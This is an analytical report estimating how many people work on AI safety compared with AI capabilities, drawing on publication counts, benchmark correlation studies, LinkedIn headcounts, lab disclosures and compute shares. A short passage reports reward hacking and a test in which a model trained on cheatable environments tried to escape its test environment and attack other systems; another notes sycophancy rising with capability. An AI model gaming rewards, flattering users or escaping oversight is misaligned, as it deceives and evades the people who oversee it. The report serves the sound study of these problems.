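| Period | AI safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | 2% |
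| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | not given | nearly 3% (calculated) |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. The rows overlap, and the difference between them is a poor measure of growth because ETO has changed its data. In the 2018–2023 edition, about 13,500 articles (30%) had American authors. The newer edition has fewer such articles, even though it covers a later period and shows American output rising by 66%. ETO updated its sources and its method of identifying authors' organisations in October 2025, which probably explains the fall. It also warns that the latest two years of data may be substantially incomplete.

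Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024) that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were on safety. This does not independently confirm the 2%, because they cited ETO's Almanac and a study from the Georgetown centre that houses ETO. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also gave about 2%, but for papers at the top machine-learning conferences.

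The share at those conferences has since risen a lot. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three largest (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. A language model sorted the papers into four categories based on their titles and abstracts. The AI safety category was narrower than ETO's, because explainability and fairness had separate categories. It contained 0.3% of papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS. *Whose Safety?* found a similar share for 2025 at its own selection of venues, 6.4% compared with 6.1% in the 2026 analysis.

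The share is larger here despite the narrower definition, probably because ETO's corpus contains a huge amount of applied work, such as AI for reading medical scans, which rarely appears at these three conferences. "About 2%" is a reasonable figure for all AI research up to 2023, but the share at conferences where researchers present new machine-learning methods is now about four times that.

### Why 1,100 people couldn't have written these papers

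ETO's 45,000 articles over six years average 7,500 a year. To write all of them, the 1,100 FTE in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would each have had to produce 6.8 articles a year without co-authors, or be named on 34 a year if each article had five authors.

Even this comparison understates the number of articles per person, because the articles are from 2018 to 2023 and the 1,100 people were counted in 2025. In 2022 the organisational count was about 400, so each person would have had to write almost 19 articles, or co-write 94 if each article had five authors. About a quarter of those 400 worked on policy and governance, which ETO mostly leaves out, so the others would have had to write even more. Nobody publishes at this rate, so most of ETO's authors must be outside the field that the organisational counts cover.

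Technical staff at safety organisations did not write most of the papers in the narrower conference count, although that count is much closer to the organisational one. It has 744 safety papers for 2025, when there were about 600 technical staff, and 1.2 papers each would be a plausible output. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also reports a search of the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Only 150 of the 954 papers available for 2026, or 16%, had a verified connection to one. The search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that raises the share only to about 17%.

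This is good evidence for the objection that organisational counts miss many academics. It doesn't show how many, because some of the other papers will be by people who wrote one paper on jailbreaks and then returned to their usual subject.

### From papers to people

Estimating the number of safety researchers from the number of papers requires knowing how many authors each paper has, how many of the papers each author wrote, and how much of the year those authors spent on safety. There seems to be no published count of the distinct authors in ETO's data, so the numbers below are only an illustration, with inputs chosen to be plausible.

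| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per year | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Authors per article | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Names on articles, with repeats | 30,000 | 37,500 | 45,000 |
| Safety articles per author that year | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Distinct authors | 15,000 | 25,000 | 37,500 |
| Share of the year spent on safety | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| FTE | 1,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

The FTE figures differ by a factor of ten, although all three columns start from the same articles. The number of authors per article accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the number of articles per author for 1.7. The share of time accounts for a factor of 4 and is also the hardest of the three to find out.

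Multiplying the number of names on articles, repeats included, by the average time each author spent on an article gives FTE without counting distinct authors. The middle column implies about seven weeks per author per article, the low column less than three weeks and the high column four months. Seven weeks seems reasonable as an average across both the student who did the experiments and the professor who commented on a draft. A survey of a few hundred authors could probably improve on this guess more cheaply than a better classifier could.

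The number of authors also depends on the length of the period counted. Over six years, 45,000 articles with five authors each have 225,000 author names in total. If the average author wrote two and a half of the articles, 90,000 different people wrote them. Someone could truthfully report that 90,000 people had published on AI safety, while the work done in an average year equaled that of 5,000 people working full-time. Many of the 90,000 would be students who had since left research.

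An analyst could count distinct authors by combining ETO's safety labels with the author records in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. ETO's *Documentation* describes a set of the labels made for that catalogue. The result would still need cleaning. ETO warns that databases sometimes split one author's articles between different versions of her name, so she would be counted as several people.

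The middle estimate of 5,000 FTE is for an average year between 2018 and 2023. If output grew steadily, researchers released about 13,600 articles in 2023, and the same assumptions would give about 9,000 FTE for that year. Both figures cover AI safety in the broad sense, including people who work on bias in hiring software or on image classifiers that fail in fog. Most of these people wouldn't describe their work as reducing existential risk.

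### Work that makes AI both safer and more capable

Even with perfect data on authors, an analyst would have to decide how to classify papers that serve both safety and capabilities. The standard example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This can teach the model both to refuse requests for help with a crime and to write better code. Many papers on this method would qualify as safety research under ETO's definition, though a company might assign the same work to its product team.

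In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued that training on people's preferences for everyday tasks can simply make models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They called such gains in general ability "capabilities externalities". Ordinary capabilities research can also improve safety as a side effect. For example, pretraining makes models more accurate and, by some measures, more robust.

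They proposed judging research by its effect on the balance between safety and general ability. Researchers would measure how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. The method makes a distinct contribution to safety if it improves the safety metric by more than the gain in general ability alone would.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that ordinary image models get half a point better at detecting unfamiliar inputs for each point of accuracy they gain. A new method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection only follows this pattern, but one that adds two points of detection without adding accuracy improves the balance between them.

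One objection is that researchers need more capable systems to study some long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities, and safety researchers can use the results when they arrive. This is a good answer for someone choosing a research project, but it is less convincing for a company whose safety team can study only the models the company builds.

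The test is better for judging a technique than for measuring the size of a field, because a paper that explains how a model stores facts may not change any score, and neither will a proposal for regulation. The conference analysis gives a rough idea of how much the disputed work affects the count. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 457 are about alignment training and 164 are about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. If all 621 were reclassified as capabilities work, the safety share for 2019–2026 would fall from 4.2% to 3.1%.

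### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks used to show progress on safety measure something different from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as that model's capabilities score.

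They then calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, which shows how similarly the two rank the models. It ranges from −100% for reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

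| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used for scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
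| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on TruthfulQA and advertise the result as progress on safety. They called this safetywashing. Negative correlations mean that more capable models did worse. These models repeated users' opinions back to them more often and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

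The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a model's score can improve without its calibration improving.

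The study covers benchmarks, and a benchmark may appear in hundreds of papers or in five, so the results don't show that half of safety researchers really work on capabilities. The study also leaves out interpretability, the largest topic in the conference analysis, with 28% of the safety papers. And a correlation between models doesn't explain why the better models score higher. One possible reason is that the companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training.

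Defenders of alignment research also reply that a very capable system could still pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. Ren and colleagues answered that if this danger persists as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't measure it. That is a strong criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't weaken the case for studying the danger.

They argued that safetywashing arises partly because people often treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work by default. Organisational headcounts that include everyone on a safety team rely on the same assumption. They also thought researchers may describe capabilities work as safety to please funders, and a classifier that reads abstracts could easily misclassify such work as safety research.

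The models in the study were from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations are out of date. Later work supports the general concern but makes it harder to state a simple rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the behaviour was unsafe. The benchmark's main score had a 76% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 16%. The main score was also easy to game, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

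Wang and colleagues also showed that small samples can be unreliable. R-Judge and another benchmark seemed to involve a trade-off when seven models were tested, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was 2% with 18 models. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a better sample, but several came from the same families, so they provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but those for the same safety property often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations were often near zero or negative. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several different things, so it doesn't prove that the tests are badly made. But any attempt to separate safety papers from capabilities papers by their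 measured results would depend on the choice of benchmark, because another benchmark with the same label could put the same paper in the other group.

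## Are there 100,000 AI capabilities researchers?

People who describe AI safety as a small field often cite a figure of 100,000 people working on AI capabilities. Todd argued in a 2022 Twitter thread that AI safety was nowhere near saturated, writing that about 100 people did safety research and more than 100,000 did capabilities research. He later said he wrote the thread off the top of his head, so the larger number was at best an informed guess.

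In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, similarly wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that the world "plausibly" had 100,000 machine-learning capabilities researchers and about 300 alignment researchers. His only evidence for the 100,000 was that 30,000 people had attended the ICML conference in 2021, and he did not explain why he multiplied that number by a little over three. Later in the essay, he used 100,000 as the number of all machine-learning and AI researchers, but he still compared them with safety researchers as though they all worked on capabilities.

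ICML 2021 was also a poor starting point. It took place online, which probably explains a spike in attendance that year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) shows that attendance at nine other conferences almost doubled in 2020, when most went virtual. For 2025, Aschenbrenner's method would give 27,000 researchers based on ICML's 8,000 attendees, or 88,000 based on NeurIPS's 26,380.

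In his 2022 count, McAleese objected to Todd's number for a different reason. He would call people capabilities researchers only if they pushed the state of the art forward, which would make the number far lower. He didn't estimate the number himself, but he thought there were almost certainly more capabilities researchers than safety researchers. 80,000 Hours wrote in its problem profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, that spending on capabilities was also hard to estimate, because data were lacking and because it was unclear which research advances dangerous capabilities.

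Since so much depends on the definition, it makes more sense to estimate four groups separately:

- people who publish on AI
- people who work as machine-learning researchers or engineers
- research and engineering staff at frontier laboratories
- people who work directly on training the most capable models

Each group is roughly a part of the one above it. The fit isn't exact, because many machine-learning engineers never publish anything.

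### People who publish on AI

The major AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had 101,120 attendees in total in 2025, which is close to 100,000 but counts someone who went to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR three times. (The report's text lists 16 conferences, but the numbers add up to this total only if ACL, a language-processing conference that appears in its charts, is included.) If the average attendee went to one and a half of these conferences, about 67,000 different people attended. Some of them will have been recruiters or students who came to look around. The total also includes people who joined online, which makes years hard to compare (Our World in Data, *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences*, 2026).

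Most people who publish on AI probably don't attend any of these conferences in a given year. In 2024, journals published about 124,000 AI papers, twice as many as all conferences combined.

A better source is a count of AI authors and inventors by Zeki, a company that collects data on technical talent. Zeki finds people through their visible output, such as papers, datasets and new models. In 2025 it counted 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The figures Stanford HAI shows for 21 countries add up to about 523,000 people.

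Zeki doesn't cover China, so the number of Chinese authors has to be estimated from publication counts. In 2024 China accounted for 17.8% of AI publications in computer science and the United States for 7.3%. If China had as many authors per publication as the United States, it would have about 537,000 authors, and the total would be 1.06 million. But the United States has many authors in Zeki's data relative to its publications. Using the average number of authors per publication for all countries outside China gives about 216,000 Chinese authors and a total of 740,000. Neither calculation is very reliable, because 39% of the publications had no known country.

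The number of publications gives a rough check. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024. If each paper has four to six authors and each author writes 1.2 to two papers a year, as in the estimate of safety authors above, a range of about 500,000 to 1.3 million people seems reasonable.

Very few of them do capabilities research in McAleese's sense. Healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialisations in Zeki's data, and many of these people presumably apply existing methods to medical problems. A student who helped with one paper also counts the same as a professor who has worked on neural networks for 20 years.

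### People who work in machine learning

National labour statistics don't count AI capabilities researchers separately. The American classification has no occupation for machine-learning engineers, so employers responding to government surveys report them as software developers, data scientists or computer research scientists. Most people in those three occupations do other work.

Another way to estimate the number is to start from the 740,000 to 1.06 million AI authors. Companies produced 11.5% of the AI publications with a known affiliation in 2024. If they also employ 11.5% of the authors, about 85,000 to 120,000 people in industry publish on AI. Most machine-learning engineers don't publish. If one in five does, which is a guess, industry has roughly 430,000 to 610,000 machine-learning engineers.

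LinkedIn profiles support the lower end of this range. In August 2025 Schons and colleagues searched the site for staff who mentioned machine learning, deep learning or reinforcement learning, then narrowed the results with keyword filters. At 20 AI organisations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, they found about 20,000 people with one filter and about 36,000 with another. Six large consultancies had about 17,000 more with either filter. These 26 employers alone had between 37,000 and 53,000 such people, so 100,000 is a plausible minimum worldwide.

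The range is therefore about 100,000 to 600,000. It leaves out people without LinkedIn profiles, including much of China's workforce. The upper end would be higher if fewer than one in five engineers published.

### What the profiles of 3 million consultants show

Mentioning machine learning on a profile is weak evidence that someone can do research in it. The consultancy study is useful because Schons and colleagues wanted to know what people could do, regardless of their job title. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the study to find out whether consultancies could supply staff for AI safety work.

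They looked for consultancies in Crunchbase, a company database, and in the affiliations on machine-learning papers, and added others from web searches and personal contacts. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine-learning services. Of these, 284 had fewer than 100 employees. The 20 with at least 10,000 employees accounted for most of the 3.27 million people in the sample.

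To count as an expert, a person had to be able to train a model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why training had gone wrong. The instructions for the language models that read the profiles excluded people who mainly used existing models (even if they adapted them to new tasks), data scientists who built dashboards, and engineers who kept models running without designing them. Many people with "machine learning" in their job title would not meet these criteria.

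Schons and colleagues ran the models on about 250,000 profiles. For the largest firms, they had only the number of people who matched each keyword filter, so they simulated individual profiles to fit those numbers. They then halved the results, based on a comparison at firms where they had both real and simulated data.

Their estimate of 1,121 experts is one for every 2,900 employees. They found no experts at 126 of the 403 firms, although all of these firms seemed to sell machine-learning services. Tata Consultancy Services had 640,000 staff, of whom 5,400 mentioned machine learning and used none of the words on an exclusion list, such as "certificate" or "customer". They estimated that Tata had 87 experts, or one for every 62 of those people.

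The estimate for Tata depends heavily on the 0.1% starting assumption for the largest firms, but the same problem appears in a comparison without it. At Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, the filter found 202 people, but Claude, one of the three language models, accepted only 25 as experts. At Google DeepMind, the filter found 1,100 people and Claude accepted 1,285. So the same words on a profile identify researchers fairly well at an AI laboratory but poorly at a consultancy.

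False matches also outnumber real experts where experts are rare. If 1% of a firm's staff were experts, only about 10% of the people the combined method accepted would be experts, given its error rates.

Schons and colleagues' estimates also suggest that firms with fewer than 1,000 employees have about half of the experts but only around 1% of the staff. This concentration is plausible, but it partly results from their starting assumption that experts made up 10% of staff in the smallest firms and 5% in medium-sized ones.

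The method also has some clear failures. It found no experts at Mila, a leading AI research institute in Quebec, although up to 424 of its 872 staff matched a filter. In the published test results, the broad filter picks out none of the 585 profiles on its own but 54 when combined with an exclusion list, which is impossible because excluding people can't increase the number of matches. The broad filter was part of the final model, so the mistake may have affected the estimates too.

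But the main finding doesn't depend on getting these details right. At Google DeepMind, the final estimate was 237 experts, less than a fifth of the number Claude accepted. If the estimate for consultancies were too low by the same factor, they would have about 6,000 experts, still fewer than one in 500 employees.

Schons and colleagues also tested some companies directly. They approached 97, more than half of which were not on their list of consultancies. Twenty applied and eight took part in the trial. Each company had three days, with the equivalent of two people working full-time, to implement a method that removes selected knowledge from a model in stages. Two machine-learning researchers scored the work, mainly on whether it was technically correct and the experiments were rigorous and reproducible.

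Three companies scored above 90% and received a recommendation for safety research, two received a conditional recommendation, and three failed because they couldn't do the work to an acceptable standard. All eight had already passed an application review, and strong applicants had also been interviewed about their most complex recent projects. With only eight companies, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The companies also picked the teams that were tested, so the trial is weak evidence about the accuracy of the 1,121 figure.

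AI agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each tried the same task eight times, and every attempt scored between 30% and 40%. Both models came out in August 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

### Staff at the frontier laboratories

In August 2025, about 18,000 people on LinkedIn listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI as their employer, according to Schons and colleagues. That count includes lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. It may also be far too high, because LinkedIn showed 6,500 people at OpenAI, while a commenter on McAleese's 2025 count cited a figure of about 3,000. If LinkedIn overstated the total by up to a factor of two, the four labs had between 9,000 and 18,000 staff.

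There is no public breakdown by type of work. If researchers and engineers made up 40% to 60% of the staff, there were between 3,600 and 10,800 of them. This leaves out the relevant teams at Meta and at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a reasonable range is 4,000 to 15,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates about 5,000 researchers, which is near the bottom of this range, as one would expect if its count excludes most engineers.

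Fewer people work directly on training the most capable models. Google's Gemini 1.5 report lists 1,135 contributors, but such lists can include people who helped for only a few weeks. In the profile study, the three language models classified between 1,750 and 2,870 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together as able to design and build complex models from scratch. Anthropic would probably add a few hundred, judging by its keyword matches. Some of these people will work on products or safety, and the study will have missed others who train frontier systems.

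The study's final estimates for the four laboratories add up to 373, which is implausibly low. A range of 1,000 to 5,000 fits the evidence better. The upper end would be right only if nearly all of the roughly 5,000 researchers at top companies helped train the best models, which is unlikely.

This group is the closest to McAleese's definition, but it leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas the laboratories use. It would exclude, for example, a professor who invented a training method used in every large model. Academia still produces most of the 100 most-cited AI papers each year, and industry's share fell from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The fall is probably partly because companies now keep more of their best work secret, so it doesn't show that academics have become more important to frontier models.

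### How fast the groups have grown

The number of AI publications in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of 8.8% a year, though growth in 2024 was only 6.3%. If the number of papers per author has stayed about the same, the number of people who publish on AI has grown at a similar rate.

Other publication counts suggest much faster growth. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication, rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020, or 45% a year. Some of the increase probably came from researchers who already published in journals and started posting their papers on arXiv too, so it overstates the growth in the number of researchers.

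There seems to be no consistent count over time of people who work in machine learning. Stanford HAI describes rising demand for AI skills across industries, and the number of AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, grew by about 24% in 2025. But one programmer can start many projects, and many of the 5.6 million projects are personal experiments, so the number of people may not have grown at the same rate. A reasonable guess is that this group grows by 10% to 25% a year.

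The laboratories have grown much faster. In early 2023 Aschenbrenner estimated that OpenAI had about 400 staff, DeepMind more than 1,000 and Anthropic just over 100, about 1,500 in total. By August 2025 LinkedIn listed 15,000 people at the same three companies, ten times as many in under two and a half years. Some of this increase isn't real growth, because DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google research group, in 2023, and LinkedIn's totals may be too high. Even if the LinkedIn total is halved, the three companies grew by about 95% a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 people in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year.

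These rates are for all staff. The number of people who train the best models has probably grown more slowly, because the companies have also hired many people to sell and support their products. No laboratory publishes that number.

The commenter who quoted the OpenAI figure concluded that the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40% a year. The commenter also mentioned that the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. The conclusion is reasonable as a rough average, but it combines companies that nearly double their staff each year with a much larger research community that may be growing by less than 10%.

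### Where 100,000 fits

Todd's and Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 is too low as a count of everyone who publishes on AI, and is at the bottom of the range for people who work in machine learning. It is about 7 to 25 times too high for research and engineering staff at frontier laboratories, and 20 to 100 times too high for people who train the most capable models.

| Group | Range in 2025 | Growth per year | Main source of error |
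|---|---|---|---|
| People who publish on AI | 500,000–1.3 million | 6–9% | Zeki has no data on China, and occasional co-authors count as much as full-time researchers |
| Machine-learning researchers and engineers | 100,000–600,000 | perhaps 10–25% | The share of engineers who publish is a guess |
| Research and engineering staff at frontier laboratories | 4,000–15,000 | about 80–95% (all staff) | LinkedIn may double the true number of staff, and the technical share is a guess |
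| People who train the most capable models | 1,000–5,000 | unknown | Profiles show what people can do, but not which project they work on |

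## Safety staff, other staff and AI agents inside the frontier laboratories

Some of the 4,000 to 15,000 researchers and engineers at frontier laboratories work on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report that grades AI companies on their safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many researchers and engineers they had working on safety. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+".

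### What the companies disclose

The institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers on teams that focus mainly on technical safety research. It told them to count each person once, under their main team. A company could probably answer this from its staff records in an afternoon.

OpenAI named the heads of its Safety Systems and Alignment groups and listed eight subteams or projects. Anthropic described teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and "red teaming", which means attacking a model to find out what harm it could do. Meta gave only the names of its teams. None of the three gave staff numbers. Google DeepMind answered other parts of the survey but seems to have left this question blank. xAI was one of four companies that didn't respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety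 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI.

Even Z.ai's number isn't quite what the institute wanted, because Z.ai described its team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. The institute had asked companies to distinguish this from longer-term research.

The other numbers come from people outside the laboratories. McAleese's 2025 list has 90 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff across four of the five big American laboratories and no entry for the fifth, xAI. The list has 30 at Google DeepMind, but one commenter thought the safety team there had more than 40 people.

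Total staff numbers are easier to find but not much more reliable. The most comparable are Schons and colleagues' LinkedIn counts from August 2025. Subtracting the counts for OpenAI and Anthropic from the combined totals leaves about 6,500 people at Google DeepMind and 3,000 at xAI. Meta told investors it had about 79,000 employees at the end of 2025, but most of them work on social networks, advertising and other products, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of its AI laboratory.

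| Company | Total staff | Technical safety FTE, McAleese's list, September 2025 | Safety staff according to the company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6,500 on LinkedIn, August 2025 (a commenter cited about 3,000) | 15 | No number given |
| Anthropic | 2,000 on LinkedIn, August 2025 | 40 | No number given |
| Google DeepMind | about 6,500 on LinkedIn, August 2025 (calculated) | 30 (a commenter said over 40) | No answer |
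| Meta | about 79,000 in the whole company, December 2025 | 5 | No number given |
| xAI | about 3,000 on LinkedIn, August 2025 (calculated) | Not listed | Did not take part |

The totals are over a year old, and if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at their earlier rates, they could easily have nearly doubled in size since then. The safety figures are also old and were probably too low even in 2025. Fifteen people at OpenAI would be fewer than two for each of the eight subteams or projects it named in 2026. McAleese said he tried to include teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that many other employees might do some safety work, which would add significantly to the total.

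McAleese's separate list of non-technical staff has ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and none at the other three, although Anthropic certainly has people who work on policy. A commenter pointed out the inconsistency, and McAleese said he would add more laboratories. Olson's estimate of a few hundred safety-focused people at AI companies seems more plausible than 90, but she was also guessing.

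### What a team's size leaves out

The institute's rule counts people by main job, so it misses safety work on other teams. It also includes only technical safety research, while the companies themselves use a wider definition. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers four areas:

- security against theft or sabotage of its models
- safeguards against dangerous use
- alignment of the models themselves
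- policy

Many of its goals, according to the roadmap, will require people from many different departments.

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences because it thought the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, disclosed that roughly 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

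Fortune (2026) described the 150 engineers as having moved to security work, but reliability and privacy are different from security. Keeping a service from crashing does nothing about catastrophic risk, while stopping outsiders from stealing a dangerous model probably does help reduce it, although it also protects valuable company property.

A count of safety staff would depend heavily on its date. A headcount in May could have included 150 more people than one in March, and one in September might have included almost none of them. Anthropic didn't say how long the engineers stayed. If they stayed three months on average, they contributed 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 FTE over the year, nearly as much as the 40 people McAleese listed for the whole company.

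Other safety work involves no transfer, because people do it as part of their ordinary jobs. Companies train models partly in reinforcement-learning environments, collections of tasks where a model earns rewards for success. If a task has a flaw, the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In April Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to find and fix such flaws. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use.

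To test the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree. These were the company's own tests, but they suggest that repairing a broken training task can be important alignment work, even though any headcount would have classed someone who spent April doing it as a member of a capabilities team.

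People at xAI may therefore do safety work even though the company has no separate safety team, but outsiders can't easily credit it for work it hasn't described.

### A safety team also needs computing power

Researchers need computing power, or compute, to study large models. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

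By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had become less of a priority than new products. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has never published the figures needed to check this.

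The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then, and its supply doubled every year. The team's 20 units would have been a fifth of the total at first, but only 2.5% of the 800 units available three years later. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20 units over four years, at 5 units a year, the team's share would have started at 5% and fallen to about 0.6%. A headcount would not reflect this, because it would count each team member as one safety researcher whether or not they could run their experiments.

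More recently, Anthropic published a measurement showing that about 6% of the compute it actually used for AI research and development (R&D) from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety, according to *AI is now building AI* (Raj). For R&D that AI systems drove, safety's share was about 12%. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) describes this as 6 to 12% going to "safety monitoring", but the two percentages have different denominators, and safety research includes much more than monitoring.

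The two figures also imply that AI-driven research uses at most half of all R&D compute, because 12% of any larger share would exceed 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, its safety work would account for 3% of all R&D compute. The remaining 3% would come from other R&D, where safety would use about 4% of the compute. This assumes that Anthropic counts AI-driven research as part of the larger total, as the names suggest.

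Anthropic warned that compute is an imperfect measure of its commitment to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of human time and comparatively little computing power. That's true, and it makes a low percentage less worrying. But outsiders can't tell from this how Anthropic decided which work to count as safety, or whether the week was typical. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic considers the estimates conservative, which outsiders can't confirm either.

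### Thirty thousand agents aren't 30,000 researchers

Counting people is less useful if AI agents do much of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. That is 15 times its total staff on LinkedIn a year earlier, and it excludes any agents on other platforms.

Counting each agent as a researcher would be a mistake. Working around the clock, 30,000 agents would work about 5 million hours a week, as many as 126,000 people working 40 hours each. But one employee can start a hundred agents to try slightly different versions of an experiment, and ninety-nine may achieve nothing. An agent might also spend most of its time waiting for a model to finish training. Anthropic hasn't published how much useful work the average agent does.

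Its other measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, comes closer to this. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it leads, doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

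These figures are self-reported. Anthropic compiled them from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today noted that the company itself mentioned the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The 26% can't be converted into a number of staff, because Claude may lead the easiest quarter of the tasks, which people used to finish quickly, and so save much less than a quarter of their time.

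The outside evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In November 2026 it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. Its researchers guessed that AI was responsible for much of the improvement, although they disagreed about some of the findings.

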